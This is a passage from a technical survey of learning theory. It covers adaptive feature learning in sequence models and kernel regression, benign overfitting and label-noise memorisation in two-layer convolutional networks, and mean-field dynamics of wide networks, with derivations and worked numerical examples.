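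Li and Lin make this precise. Let $\Phi(\delta)$ be the number of true coefficients of size at least $\delta$, and let $\Psi(\delta)$ be the sum of the squares of the smaller ones. If the positions of the large coefficients satisfy the condition just given, the expected risk at a time of order $1/\epsilon$ is at most of order

$$\epsilon^2\bigl[\Phi(\epsilon) + \epsilon^{-1/\gamma}\bigr] + \Psi\bigl(\epsilon\ln(1/\epsilon)\bigr).$$

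The first term is the noise in the coefficients worth learning. The second comes from the roughly $\epsilon^{-1/\gamma}$ modes with initial eigenvalues above $\epsilon$, which the network fits quickly even if they contain only noise. The last term is the signal in coefficients too small to grow substantially.

Misalignment raises the fixed-feature risk but leaves the exponent of this bound unchanged. As before, the $k$th largest coefficient has size $k^{-(p+1)/2}$ and sits at position $k^q$ in the eigenvalue order, with $q=1$ meaning no misalignment. If $\gamma \ge (p+1)/2$, the risks are

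$$\epsilon^{2p/(p+1)} \;\text{ with both weights trained}, \qquad \epsilon^{2p/(p+q)} \;\text{ with fixed features},$$

where the first omits a factor of $(\ln(1/\epsilon))^{2p/(p+1)}$. The stopping times differ even more. The fixed-feature model needs a time of order $\epsilon^{-2q\gamma/(p+q)}$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $p=1$ and $\gamma=2$, this is 10,000 if $q=1$ and about 215,000 if $q=2$, ignoring constants. With both weights trained, it is about 100 in either case. A user still has to choose the constant in front of $1/\epsilon$, which the theorem does not specify.

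The logarithmic factor is large at ordinary sample sizes. For $p=1$, $q=2$, $\sigma=1$ and 10,000 examples, the bound for training both layers, including this factor, is 0.046, the same as for fixed features. Training both layers has the lower bound only with more data. At $10^8$ examples, its bound is 0.0009, compared with 0.0022 for fixed features.

Simulations suggest the bound is pessimistic. For $p=1$ and $q=2$, the risk fell as $n^{-0.5}$ with both weights trained and as $n^{-0.33}$ with fixed features. These are the rates the theory predicts if the logarithm is dropped. Li and Lin stopped each run at the oracle time, so they did not test a practical stopping rule. But the oracle times for the two-weight model grew as $n^{0.5}$, which supports the order $1/\epsilon$.

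A wider set of runs used only 2,000 to 4,000 examples, too narrow a range to estimate an exponent precisely. The fitted exponents were between 0.45 and 0.50 for $p=1$, and between 0.50 and 0.52 for $p=0.6$ and $q=2$, where the theoretical value is 0.375. Li and Lin attribute the discrepancies to finite sample size.

### Coefficients near the noise level

The same analysis bounds the trained eigenvalues at the stopping time. If a true coefficient is larger than a constant times $\epsilon\ln(1/\epsilon)$, then with high probability its eigenvalue $a_j^2$ grows to at least a constant times $|\theta_j|$. If the true coefficient is at most $\epsilon$ and the initial eigenvalue is below a constant times $\epsilon$, the eigenvalue stays within a constant factor of its initial value. The first bound reflects the conserved quantity, which makes $a^2$ and $\beta^2$ nearly equal, and so both close to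 $|z|$, when $a\beta$ is close to $z$ and $\lambda$ is small.

Coefficients between the two thresholds cannot be distinguished from noise. With 10,000 examples and $\sigma=1$, this range runs from about 0.01 to 0.046, ignoring constants. A coefficient of 0.03 may grow or stay near zero, depending on its noise and its initial eigenvalue. The risk bound assumes that none of the coefficients in this range is learned, which gives the bound its logarithmic factor.

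### Large initial eigenvalues and what depth adds

Since $a^2 = \lambda + \beta^2$, a learned eigenvalue cannot fall below its initial value. Training can make the model learn a signal mode earlier, but it cannot slow down a noise mode that starts with a large eigenvalue. Suppose the noise observation of 0.1 has an initial eigenvalue of 1, while the signal observation of 1 still has one of 0.01. By $t=5$, the model has learned the signal, but it has also fitted more than 99% of the noise.

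Smaller initial weights can correct this. With both eigenvalues divided by 1,000, the model has fitted 99.9% of the signal and 1.8% of the noise at $t=10$. With fixed features, the same change would only make training 1,000 times slower. The initial scale therefore affects which coefficients the model learns first, which is consistent with Woodworth and colleagues' result for sparse targets.

Li and Lin reduce the effect of large eigenvalues by adding depth. They write the coefficient as

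$$\hat\theta_j = a_j\,b_j^D\,\beta_j,$$

with $D$ extra layers and a common initial value $b_0$ of order $\epsilon^{1/(D+2)}$. The noise from large initial eigenvalues then adds $\epsilon^2\,\epsilon^{-2/((D+2)\gamma)}$ to the risk instead of $\epsilon^2\,\epsilon^{-1/\gamma}$. For slowly decaying eigenvalues, with $\gamma=1.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this is equivalent to the noise of about 66 modes without extra layers, 16 with one and 8 with two. The condition for reaching the near-optimal rate also relaxes, to $\gamma\ge(p+1)/(D+2)$. Training takes longer, with a stopping time of order $\epsilon^{-(2D+2)/(D+2)}$, or about 460 instead of 100 for one extra layer.

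These results do not isolate the effect of depth, because a small $b_0$ also multiplies every initial eigenvalue by $b_0^{2D}$, and smaller initial eigenvalues help the model even without extra layers. The simulation results are also mixed. In the hardest case for large eigenvalues ($\gamma=1.1$, $p=3$, $q=2$), the fitted exponent rose from 0.67 to 0.72 with one extra layer and to the theoretical value of 0.75 with two. For $\gamma=3$, $p=0.6$ and $q=1$, one extra layer lowered the exponent from 0.36 to 0.30.

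### From separate coordinates to regression

This analysis assumes that each coefficient evolves independently, but the modes interact slightly on a real training set. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* proposed the sequence model as a prototype for networks with adaptive features, but at the time the model's full equivalence to regression was a hypothesis even for kernel gradient flow.

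*Diagonal Over-parameterization in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces as an Adaptive Feature Model* (Li and Lin, 2025) proves the result directly for kernel regression on $n$ random examples. Stopping at a time of order $\sqrt n$ gives a risk of order $n^{-p/(p+1)}$, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least $1 - C/n^2$ for some constant $C$. The stopping time is the same as before, since $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

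The proof treats the overlap between modes as a disturbance to each mode's own equation. For the signal modes, the disturbance is at most a small fraction of the largest remaining error among them, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ from label noise and weak modes. As long as the first part is larger, training eventually halves the largest error. The disturbance then halves too, and the argument repeats. Each round takes time inversely proportional to the remaining error, up to a logarithmic factor, so the later rounds account for most of the total time, which stays within order $\sqrt n$. Over the same period, the total disturbance to the noise modes is too small to make them grow rapidly.

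The result requires a common bound on the size of all the modes, which holds for sines and cosines, and a finite sum of the absolute values of the true coefficients, which limits the number of signal modes that can disturb one another. For power-law coefficients, the second condition means $p>1$, so the theorem does not cover the simulated case $p=1$. The bound on noise eigenvalues is also weaker than in the sequence model, because it allows them to grow by a factor that increases with $n$, though more slowly than any power of $n$.

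When inputs are strongly correlated, the coordinates no longer learn almost independently. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse linear regression in which each coefficient is a product of trainable weights that start extremely close to zero. Coefficients then grow one at a time. In a network with three weights per coefficient and initial scale $s$, the first coefficients take off after

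$$t \approx \frac{D^+}{s\,|v_0|},$$

where $v_0$ is the correlation between the input coordinate and the labels, and $D^+$ depends only on the relative sizes of the initial weights. The coefficient with the shortest time grows first. The network then quickly refits all the coefficients that have grown, which changes the remaining error and therefore the correlations that determine the next one. With correlated inputs, fitting one coefficient can thus delay another that looked equally important at the start.

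The analysis covers training up to the point where the network fits every label. Among all solutions that fit the labels exactly, training reaches the one with the smallest weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This solution therefore fits any label noise, and the paper does not study when to stop training before that happens.

### Measuring whether the features improve

A good test error does not show whether the features have improved, because the output weights affect it too. One way to judge the features alone is to rank the modes by their learned eigenvalues, keep the first $k$ and calculate

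$$k\,\epsilon^2 + \text{the sum of } \theta_j^2 \text{ over the modes left out}.$$

Li and Lin (2025), in *Supporting Evidence for the Adaptive Feature Program Across Diverse Models*, call this the feature error and choose the cutoff that minimises it. In the earlier example, with 100 noise modes ahead of the signal mode, a squared signal of 1 and $\epsilon^2=0.1$, keeping no modes gives the lowest error, 1. If the signal mode came first, the minimum would be 0.1.

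They prove that in the two-weight sequence model, the feature error falls steadily from the start of training until a time of order $\sqrt{n/\ln n}$. If the initial eigenvalues decay fast enough, it drops over that period from the misaligned rate $n^{-p/(p+q)}$ to nearly $n^{-p/(p+1)}$. For regression on real samples, the modes interact, so they prove only a series of upper bounds that fall in steps, which does not rule out temporary increases in the error. In simulations, the feature error followed similar curves in both settings.

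*Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* uses a closely related measure, the effective span dimension, which is the smallest $k$ for which the squared signal outside the first $k$ modes is at most $k\epsilon^2$. In the same example it is 10, and it would be 1 if the signal mode came first. For a fixed ordering of the modes, no estimator can guarantee a risk much below $K\epsilon^2$ for all targets whose effective span dimension is at most $K$. Keeping the first $K$ modes achieves a risk of order $K\epsilon^2$.

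For models with at least one extra layer, the paper proves that this dimension is no larger at a suitable later time than at an earlier one. The theorem requires a clear gap between strong and weak coefficients and no near-ties among most of the strong ones. It can also fail when too many strong coefficients start behind weak ones, which is the case where reordering would help most.

In simulations with 10,000 examples and 15 nonzero coefficients among 5,000, training barely changed the alignment when it was already perfect and improved it most when it was worst. The model without extra layers improved sooner, but deeper models eventually reached a lower dimension. A lower dimension does not guarantee a lower error for the trained model, because the same noisy data determine both the order of the modes and their coefficients. In these runs, however, the error of an estimator using the learned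 order also tended to fall.

### When the right mode is not on the list

Training in these models changes the eigenvalues but not the modes, so the target must have a few large coefficients in the initial modes to stand out from the noise. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the modes are products of polynomials in the individual coordinates, and the target is a pure quadratic function of one direction, with mean square one. If that direction is a coordinate axis, one coefficient equals 1 and the model learns it quickly. If the direction weights all coordinates equally, the same target spreads over about 5,000 modes, and no coefficient exceeds 0.015. With 1,000 examples and $\sigma^2=0.25$, the noise in each coefficient is about 0.016, so the target's coefficients are no larger than the noise.

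To learn such a target efficiently, a model must change the modes too. In their paper on feature error, Li and Lin study features that are polynomials of $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is a trainable, randomly initialised direction. The target is an unknown function of a single direction $w_*$. At first the model learns the coefficient of the lowest-degree nonconstant polynomial in the target, while $w$ hardly changes. That coefficient then moves $w$ towards $w_*$, and better alignment makes the coefficient grow further. Once $w$ is roughly aligned with $w_*$, the remaining excess feature error falls exponentially to a level set by the noise.

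If the lowest degree is $r_0$, the time needed to find the direction is at most of order $\ln d + d^{\,r_0-1}$, so training may make little visible progress for a long time when $r_0$ is large. The guarantee requires more than about $d^{\,2r_0}$ examples. For the quadratic target in 100 dimensions, that is $10^8$, far more than a fixed-feature model needs to estimate all 5,000 quadratic coefficients accurately. Li and Lin acknowledge that this requirement is not optimal. The theorem therefore shows how gradient flow can find a direction despite noise, but not that this saves data. It applies to noisy coefficients, not to individual training examples.

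## Classification: the shared pattern and the memorised examples

In regression, a network that trains both layers learns strong coefficients first because they grow faster. In classification with flipped labels, the order of learning also depends on repetition, because a class pattern recurs in many training examples while the random details of an input occur in only one. The network may therefore learn the pattern first, classify mislabelled examples by their true class for a while, and memorise their wrong labels later.

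### A pattern patch and a noise patch

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analysed this competition in a simplified model of images. Each input has two patches of $d$ numbers. One patch is $y\mu$, where $\mu$ is a fixed pattern and $y=\pm1$ is the true class. The other is $\xi$, a vector of Gaussian numbers with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$, independent of the class. (Earlier, $\xi$ stood for label noise, but here it is part of the input, and the label noise consists of flipped labels.) A network can fit the training set by recognising $\mu$, which works on any input, or by recognising each example's $\xi_i$, which works only on that example.

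The network applies every neuron to both patches with the same weights, which makes it convolutional:

$$f(x) = \frac1m\sum_k a_k\bigl[\sigma(w_k\cdot y\mu) + \sigma(w_k\cdot \xi)\bigr].$$

Half of the network's $2m$ neurons have $a_k=+1$ and half have $a_k=-1$. Training changes only the $w_k$, which start at small random values. The sign of $f$ is the predicted class. The loss on an example $x$ with observed label $\tilde y$ is the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-\tilde y f(x)})$.

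### Splitting each weight vector

For one neuron with output sign $a$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{a}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,\tilde y_i\bigl[\sigma'(w\cdot y_i\mu)\,y_i\mu + \sigma'(w\cdot\xi_i)\,\xi_i\bigr], \qquad g_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\tilde y_i f(x_i)}} .$$

The residual $g_i$ is ½ when the output is zero and approaches zero as the network fits the observed label with confidence. The right side contains only multiples of $\mu$ and of the training noise patches, so at any time

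$$w = w(0) + a\,\gamma\,\frac{\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2} + \sum_{i=1}^n \rho_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}.$$

This is the signal-noise decomposition of Cao and colleagues. The signal coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much of the pattern the neuron has learned, and $\rho_i$ how much of example $i$'s noise patch it has memorised. Matching terms gives

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,y_i\tilde y_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot y_i\mu), \qquad \frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \frac{\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}{nm}\,a\,\tilde y_i\,g_i\,\sigma'(w\cdot\xi_i).$$

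The first equation adds up contributions from many examples, because they all contain $\mu$ or $-\mu$. An example with a correct label raises $\gamma$ and one with a flipped label lowers it. The second equation has a single term, because no other example contains $\xi_i$. (Two random patches overlap slightly, but in high dimensions the overlap is negligible.)

With ReLU, a neuron responds to $\mu$ or to $-\mu$ but not to both, so about half the examples feed $\gamma$ at a time. About half of the neurons with the right sign respond to a given $\xi_i$. While all residuals are near ½, and with a fraction $r$ of flipped labels, the averages over neurons therefore grow in the ratio

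$$\frac{\text{signal coefficient}}{\text{noise coefficient of one example}} \approx (1-2r)\,n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma_\xi\sqrt d}.$$

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the length of the pattern $\mu$ divided by the length of a typical noise patch. With 100 examples and 10% of labels flipped, the signal coefficient grows faster than the noise coefficients if the SNR is above about 1/9.

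Cao and colleagues studied training without flipped labels and replaced ReLU by its $q$th power, with $q>2$. A coefficient's growth rate then depends on its current size, so the first coefficient to grow rapidly dominates. Signal starts growing rapidly after a time proportional to $\lVert\mu\rVert^{-q}$, and noise after a time proportional to $n(\sigma_\xi\sqrt d)^{-q}$. The ratio of the noise time to the signal time is $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$.

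If this ratio is large enough, the network learns the pattern, the noise coefficients stay near their initial scale, and the test loss is at most $6\varepsilon + e^{-n^2}$ when the training loss reaches $\varepsilon$. If the ratio is small enough, the training loss still reaches $\varepsilon$, but the network has memorised the noise patches and its test loss stays at a constant level. The theorem requires a very high dimension $d$, at least of order $m^4n^4$ for $q=3$, ignoring logarithms.

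### Two stages with flipped labels

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, added flipped labels and used ordinary ReLU. Their key condition is that $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is of constant order, so that signal and noise coefficients stay comparable and either can overtake the other. They show that the output is then determined, up to a small error, by the averages $\bar\gamma$ and $\bar\rho_i$ over the relevant neurons:

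$$\tilde y_i f(x_i) \approx \begin{cases}\bar\gamma + \bar\rho_i & \text{if the label is correct,}\\ \bar\rho_i - \bar\gamma & \text{if it is flipped.}\end{cases}$$

The first stage lasts $T_1$ steps, where $T_1$ is of order $nm/(\eta\sigma_\xi^2 d)$. At its end, the signal coefficients exceed all the noise coefficients, and the network assigns every example to its true class, even if the example is mislabelled.

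These successes change how much each group of examples contributes to the gradient. On correctly labelled examples, the pattern and the noise patch both support the label, so the residuals shrink quickly. On mislabelled examples, the pattern opposes the label, so the residuals stay large and the noise coefficients keep growing. The mislabelled examples also push $\gamma$ down, and it can fall for a time. It can't fall to zero, because a smaller $\gamma$ makes the correctly labelled examples harder to fit and the mislabelled ones easier, which causes the gradient to increase $\gamma$ again.

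By the time the training loss has converged to a small value, the average noise coefficient exceeds the average signal coefficient on a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples, and the network predicts the wrong labels they were given. Once the average loss is below $(\ln 2)/n$, the network must have fitted all the mislabelled examples, because any example whose training label it fails to predict adds at least $(\ln 2)/n$ to the average.

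A simplified calculation shows the timing. Ignore the initial weights and the overlaps between noise patches, treat all neurons of one sign alike, and let the two classes have the same flip rate. The signal coefficient then accumulates the same residuals as the noise coefficients, so at every moment

$$\bar\gamma = n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\bigl[(1-r)\,\bar\rho_{\text{correct}} - r\,\bar\rho_{\text{flipped}}\bigr].$$

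For $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=20$ and $r=0.1$, solving the equations numerically gives the following values, with time in units of $2nm/(\sigma_\xi^2 d)$:

| Time | Signal coefficient | Noise coefficient, correct label | Noise coefficient, flipped label | Prediction on mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.06 | True class |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 0.74 | True class |
| 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.39 | 2.3 | Undecided |
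| 10 | 3.0 | 0.65 | 4.3 | Flipped label |

The signal coefficient does not shrink in this run. Memorisation overtakes it.

Growth slows after that. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks*, Kou, Chen and Gu (2023) prove that, for fully connected networks with nearly orthogonal inputs, the loss falls as $1/t$, the weights grow only as $\ln t$, and all training examples end up fitted by the same relative margin. If the margins also equalise here, the noise coefficients of mislabelled examples eventually reach 2.3 times the signal coefficient.

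Han and colleagues' experiment used the same two values, with 100 examples, 2,000 dimensions per patch and 200 steps of size 0.1. Accuracy on the flipped labels first dropped to zero and then gradually rose, while the largest noise coefficients on mislabelled examples overtook the largest signal coefficient. They also trained a VGG network, a deep convolutional network, on two classes of CIFAR-10 with a flip rate of 20%. Accuracy on the flipped labels again fell at first and later reached 100%. A method that attributes predictions to pixels highlighted wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, and scattered background details at epochs 81 and 121. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

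The experiments include flip rates far higher than the proof covers. The proof's constants allow at most about 0.6% of labels to be flipped, and no other choice of constants within the same argument raises this limit above 0.7%. In the proof's worked example, $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ lies between 5.24 and 5.49, but this narrow range is less restrictive because other constants widen it.

### Stopping after the first stage

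If training stops at $T_1$, the test error is at most $e^{-d/(Cn)}$ for some constant $C$. Since the theorem requires $d$ to exceed $n^2$, this bound is tiny for large $n$. The training loss at $T_1$ also separates correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones perfectly, since the former have a loss of at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the loss of an output of zero, and the latter have at least that. This supports a common practice of discarding or down-weighting examples with a high loss early in training. Nobody can calculate $T_1$ for real data, so Han and colleagues suggest stopping when validation accuracy peaks.

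Other studies have found the same order of learning. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models trained on partly corrupted labels tended to learn consistent structure first and fit the corrupted labels later. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that language models trained on sums, some with wrong answers, at first answered even those sums correctly and only later reproduced the wrong answers. *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (2023) proves that correctly labelled points reach almost zero loss first, though for a different loss function.

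Networks don't always fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), two-layer networks learning modular arithmetic (addition with remainders) fitted the wrong labels first, with several optimisers. The same happened early in training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when each step used the full training set. The patch model can't produce this order, because a positive signal coefficient always helps the network fit the correct labels and hinders it from fitting the flipped ones. Without a positive coefficient, the network would fit both kinds at the same speed.

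### Where the harm comes from

Memorising a wrong label does not necessarily affect predictions on new inputs. Han and colleagues prove that after convergence the test error is at least half the lower of the two classes' label-flip rates, but this result is for unusual test inputs. Each contains the pattern for its true class and a noise patch from a random training example, with fresh noise added.

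This explains the size of the bound. With a flip rate of 10%, one test input in ten carries the noise patch of a mislabelled example. The network has memorised a label for that patch, and this outweighs the shared pattern. The test input's class is independent of the patch, so the memorised label is wrong half the time, which gives an error of 5%. If no labels are flipped, the error on the same test is small after convergence even though the patches are still reused, provided $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above some constant.

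The memorised labels have little effect on how the network classifies an input with a completely fresh noise patch. Two independent patches overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$ of their squared length, so the combined effect of $n$ memorised patches is of order $\sqrt{n/d}$ times a typical noise coefficient. In the simplified calculation at time 10, with 100 examples and 2,000 dimensions, a fresh patch typically changes a neuron's response by about 0.3, compared with a signal of 3.0, so the network classifies almost every new input correctly even though it has fitted every flipped label.

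Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already proved a similar result for the same architecture in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their test labels are also flipped at rate $p$, so $p$ is the lowest possible test error. If $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4$ is large compared with $\sigma_\xi^4 d$, the converged network's test error exceeds $p$ by at most an exponentially small amount. If $n\lVert\mu\rVert^4$ is small compared with $\sigma_\xi^4 d$, the error is at least $p+0.1$.

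| | Han and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | Constant order | Small |
| Mislabelled examples after the first stage | Assigned to their true class | Already fitted to the flipped label |
| Noise patch in a test input | A training patch plus fresh noise | Entirely fresh |
| Labels used to measure test error | True classes | Labels with the same flip rate |
| Test error after convergence | At least half the smaller flip rate | Close to the best possible, if the signal is strong enough |

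In Kou and colleagues' setting, noise coefficients dominate from the start, so the network never goes through a stage of ignoring the flipped labels. It still learns the shared pattern. Each example's margin depends almost entirely on its own noise coefficient, and an example with a larger margin has a smaller residual, so its margin grows more slowly. This keeps the residuals within a constant factor of one another, so when few labels are flipped, the correctly labelled examples always outweigh the flipped ones in the equation for $\gamma$.

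The success condition is also equivalent to requiring that $(n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2)^2\,d/n$ be large. So in high dimensions, the signal coefficient can be much smaller than the noise coefficients and still determine the predicted class of a new input.

The two theorems assume different values of $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reusing patches. One of Kou and colleagues' simulations comes closer. It used 20 training examples, 100 dimensions, a pattern of length 5 and a flip rate of 10%, so $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ was 5, close to the range in Han and colleagues' worked example. The training loss went to zero and the error on fresh test inputs fell to 10%, the lowest possible.

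Han and colleagues justify their test inputs as a model of spurious features, which occur in both training and test data but have no causal relation to the class. This is plausible for near-copies, or for new photographs taken against a background from the training set. For independent inputs, their theorem does not show that training past $T_1$ does harm, and a validation set of such inputs might not show a peak at $T_1$. Their VGG experiment does not settle the question, because throughout the run the network trained on flipped labels had lower test accuracy than the one trained on correct labels, even before it had memorised the flipped labels.

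### Fresh flips at every step

A network can memorise a wrong label only if the label stays the same. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) base a training method on this in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR*. All the training labels are correct, but before each gradient step the algorithm flips each label with probability $p$, independently of earlier steps. They analyse squared ReLU with small $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, where the noise coefficients grow first. They prove that ordinary gradient descent in this setting reaches almost zero training loss but has a test error of at least 0.24. They state that label-noise gradient descent has a test error of at most $2e^{-Cd/n^2}$, while its training loss stays at a constant level.

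The flips limit memorisation because they have little effect on an uncertain prediction and a large effect on a confident one. If the output favours an example's correct label by $F$, an unflipped label pushes it up in proportion to $1/(1+e^F)$ and a flipped one pushes it down in proportion to $1/(1+e^{-F})$. With flip probability $p$, the average push is zero at $F=\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 2.2 for $p=0.1$. Noise coefficients therefore fluctuate around a constant level, while Huang and colleagues argue that the signal coefficient keeps growing exponentially.

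This last step can't hold for very small step sizes, although the theorem's conditions allow them. As the steps shrink, the flips average out and training follows gradient flow on the average loss. Once the noise coefficients have brought every example to the balance point, the average push on the signal is also zero. In this limit, if each neuron's response to its noise patches grows by a factor $A$, its response to the pattern grows only by $A^{\,n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2/2}$. For $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=0.1$, if the noise responses grow a thousandfold, the response to the pattern grows by 41%.

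Larger steps can produce the claimed effect. Raising a noise coefficient by a fraction $x$ and then lowering it by the same fraction multiplies it by $1-x^2$, so fluctuations keep it slightly below the balance point, which leaves a small average push towards the correct labels. The signal coefficient averages this push over many examples, so it fluctuates much less and can keep growing.

In the experiments, which used 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions, 40 neurons and a step size of 0.5, a single step could change a noise coefficient by up to about 12%. Ordinary gradient descent drove the training loss close to zero but predicted poorly. With label-noise gradient descent, which flipped 10% of the labels afresh at each step, the loss hovered around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily over 2,000 steps. Huang and colleagues also trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency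 noise. Label-noise gradient descent had the higher test accuracy at every noise level, and the gap widened as the image noise increased.

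## Large networks learn features first and overfit later

In the patch model of images, a network learned the shared pattern before it memorised the wrong labels. Montanari and Urbani find a similar order in regression and calculate how it depends on the network's size. With small initial weights, the time a wide network takes to learn the relevant feature does not depend on its width, but the time it takes to fit the noise grows with the width. Fitting the noise then destroys part of what the network has learned, so the late rise in test error is not due to variance alone.

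### One hidden direction

Each input is a list of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its label is

$$y = \varphi(u\cdot x) + \xi .$$

The unit vector $u$ is the hidden direction, $\varphi$ is a function of one variable, and the label noise $\xi$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The network multiplies its sum by $1/m$, and its first-layer weights $w_i$ have length one. These weights start in random directions, all the second-layer weights start at the same value $a_0$, and training changes both layers. The ratio $\alpha = n/(md)$ stays fixed as $n$, $d$ and $m$ grow. This ratio is roughly the number of examples per weight, so a network with $\alpha=0.3$ is overparameterised.

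Because the neurons start alike, two numbers describe most of what happens during training: the second-layer weight $a$ and the projection $v = w_i\cdot u$. A neuron with $v=1$ points along the hidden direction $u$, while one pointing in a random direction in high dimension has $v\approx 0$.

The times below are in Montanari and Urbani's units, each equal to $n/d = \alpha m$ of the time units used so far, and the errors include the factor of ½ that they use.

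In one of the paper's examples, the activation and the target are the same cubic polynomial. It is the sum of two uncorrelated components, a linear one with mean square 0.9 and a cubic one with mean square 1/6. In the paper's notation, $h(q) = 0.9q + q^3/6$, where $h(q)$ is the average product of two neurons' outputs when their weight vectors have inner product $q$. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$, so the best possible test error is $\sigma^2/2 = 0.045$. The network reaches this error if every neuron has $v=1$ and $a=1$.

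### Equations for a few averages

Tracking all $md+m$ weights individually is impractical, so Montanari and Urbani use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered magnets that tracks a few averaged quantities instead. Here, these quantities are the second-layer weight, the projection, the inner products between weight vectors at two times, and the responses, which measure how a small push to one neuron changes the weights later. When $n$ and $d$ go to infinity in proportion, these quantities no longer depend on the particular data or initial weights, and they satisfy a closed set of equations. The equations contain integrals over the past because the network trains on the same examples throughout, so its current errors depend on how it has already adapted to them. Since all neurons start alike, six functions of time are enough to describe training at any width.

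The analysis also rests on a Gaussian approximation. The error on one example, $y_i - f(x_i)$, is a random function of the weights because the example is random. Montanari and Urbani replace it with a Gaussian random function with the same mean and covariance. This replacement does not change the expected test error for given weights, which depends only on second moments, but it can change the path that training takes. Exact equations exist, but they are harder to analyse for wide networks.

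To find out what happens at large $m$, Montanari and Urbani guess how each quantity scales with $m$ in a given period, check that the guess solves the equations to leading order, and compare it with numerical solutions at increasing widths. They call this procedure heuristic.

### Why noise takes so long to fit

Suppose first that the labels are pure noise. Noise correlates only weakly with any neuron, so by Bartlett's bound the second-layer weights must reach order $\sigma\sqrt{n/d}$ before the network can interpolate. Since $n/d=\alpha m$, the requirement is

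$$a \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma}{L}\sqrt{\alpha m}.$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the second-layer weights and $L$ depends only on the activation. With $\alpha=0.3$, $\sigma=0.3$ and $L=1$, the weights must reach 1.6 in a network of 100 neurons and 16 in a network of 10,000.

The weak correlation between noise and neurons also makes these weights grow slowly. Gradient flow changes a second-layer weight at the rate

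$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \alpha\cdot\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr)\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x_j).$$

While the remaining errors are mostly noise, the average is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$ for any direction $w_i$, so the weight grows at a rate of at most order $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/m}$. The weight therefore takes a time of order $m$ to reach a size of order $\sqrt m$.

According to the mean-field equations, when a network is trained on pure noise from a small initialisation, its neurons take a time of order $\sqrt m$ to turn towards directions that happen to correlate with the noise. During this time each neuron moves like gradient flow in a spherical spin glass, a standard model of a disordered magnet, and the energy that flow reaches sets the growth rate of $a$. For the cubic example with $\alpha=0.3$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.6, $a$ eventually grows as about $0.22\,t/\sqrt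 m$. By then the first-layer weights have turned through large angles, but the training error is still close to that of a network that outputs zero. It falls appreciably only when $a$ reaches order $\sqrt m$.

### Learning the direction

Now let the labels contain a signal, and start from $a_0=1$. A neuron with projection $v$ picks up the target's linear component with strength $v$ and its cubic component with strength $v^3$. The prediction therefore contains a fraction $av$ of the linear component and $av^3$ of the cubic one. For a very wide network at times of order one, the training and test errors are both

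$$\frac12\Bigl[\sigma^2 + 0.9\,(1-av)^2 + \tfrac16\,(1-av^3)^2\Bigr],$$

and the weights follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \alpha a(1-v^2)\Bigl[0.9(1-av)+\tfrac12v^2(1-av^3)\Bigr],$$

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \alpha\Bigl[0.9\,v(1-av)+\tfrac16v^3(1-av^3)\Bigr].$$

The training and test errors agree because there are $\alpha m$ examples per input dimension, a number that grows with the network's width. At training times of order one, the network cannot yet fit the random peculiarities of its training set.

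At the start $v=0$, and the linear component alone pushes the neurons towards $u$, at the rate $0.9\,\alpha a$. A target without a linear component would give no such push, which is why the analysis assumes that there is one. Solving the equations numerically for $\alpha=0.3$ gives:

| Time | Projection $v$ | Second-layer weight $a$ | Linear part learned | Cubic part learned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
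| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.578 |
| 3.3 | 0.58 | 1.17 | 68% | 23% | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 104% | 67% | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 101% | 95% | 0.045 |

The network learns the linear component first, and $a$ temporarily exceeds one to compensate for the imperfect alignment. The final phase of training is slow because the gap between $v$ and one shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$. But a sufficiently wide network still comes close to the best possible error long before it can fit any noise.

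### A plateau, then the loss of the feature

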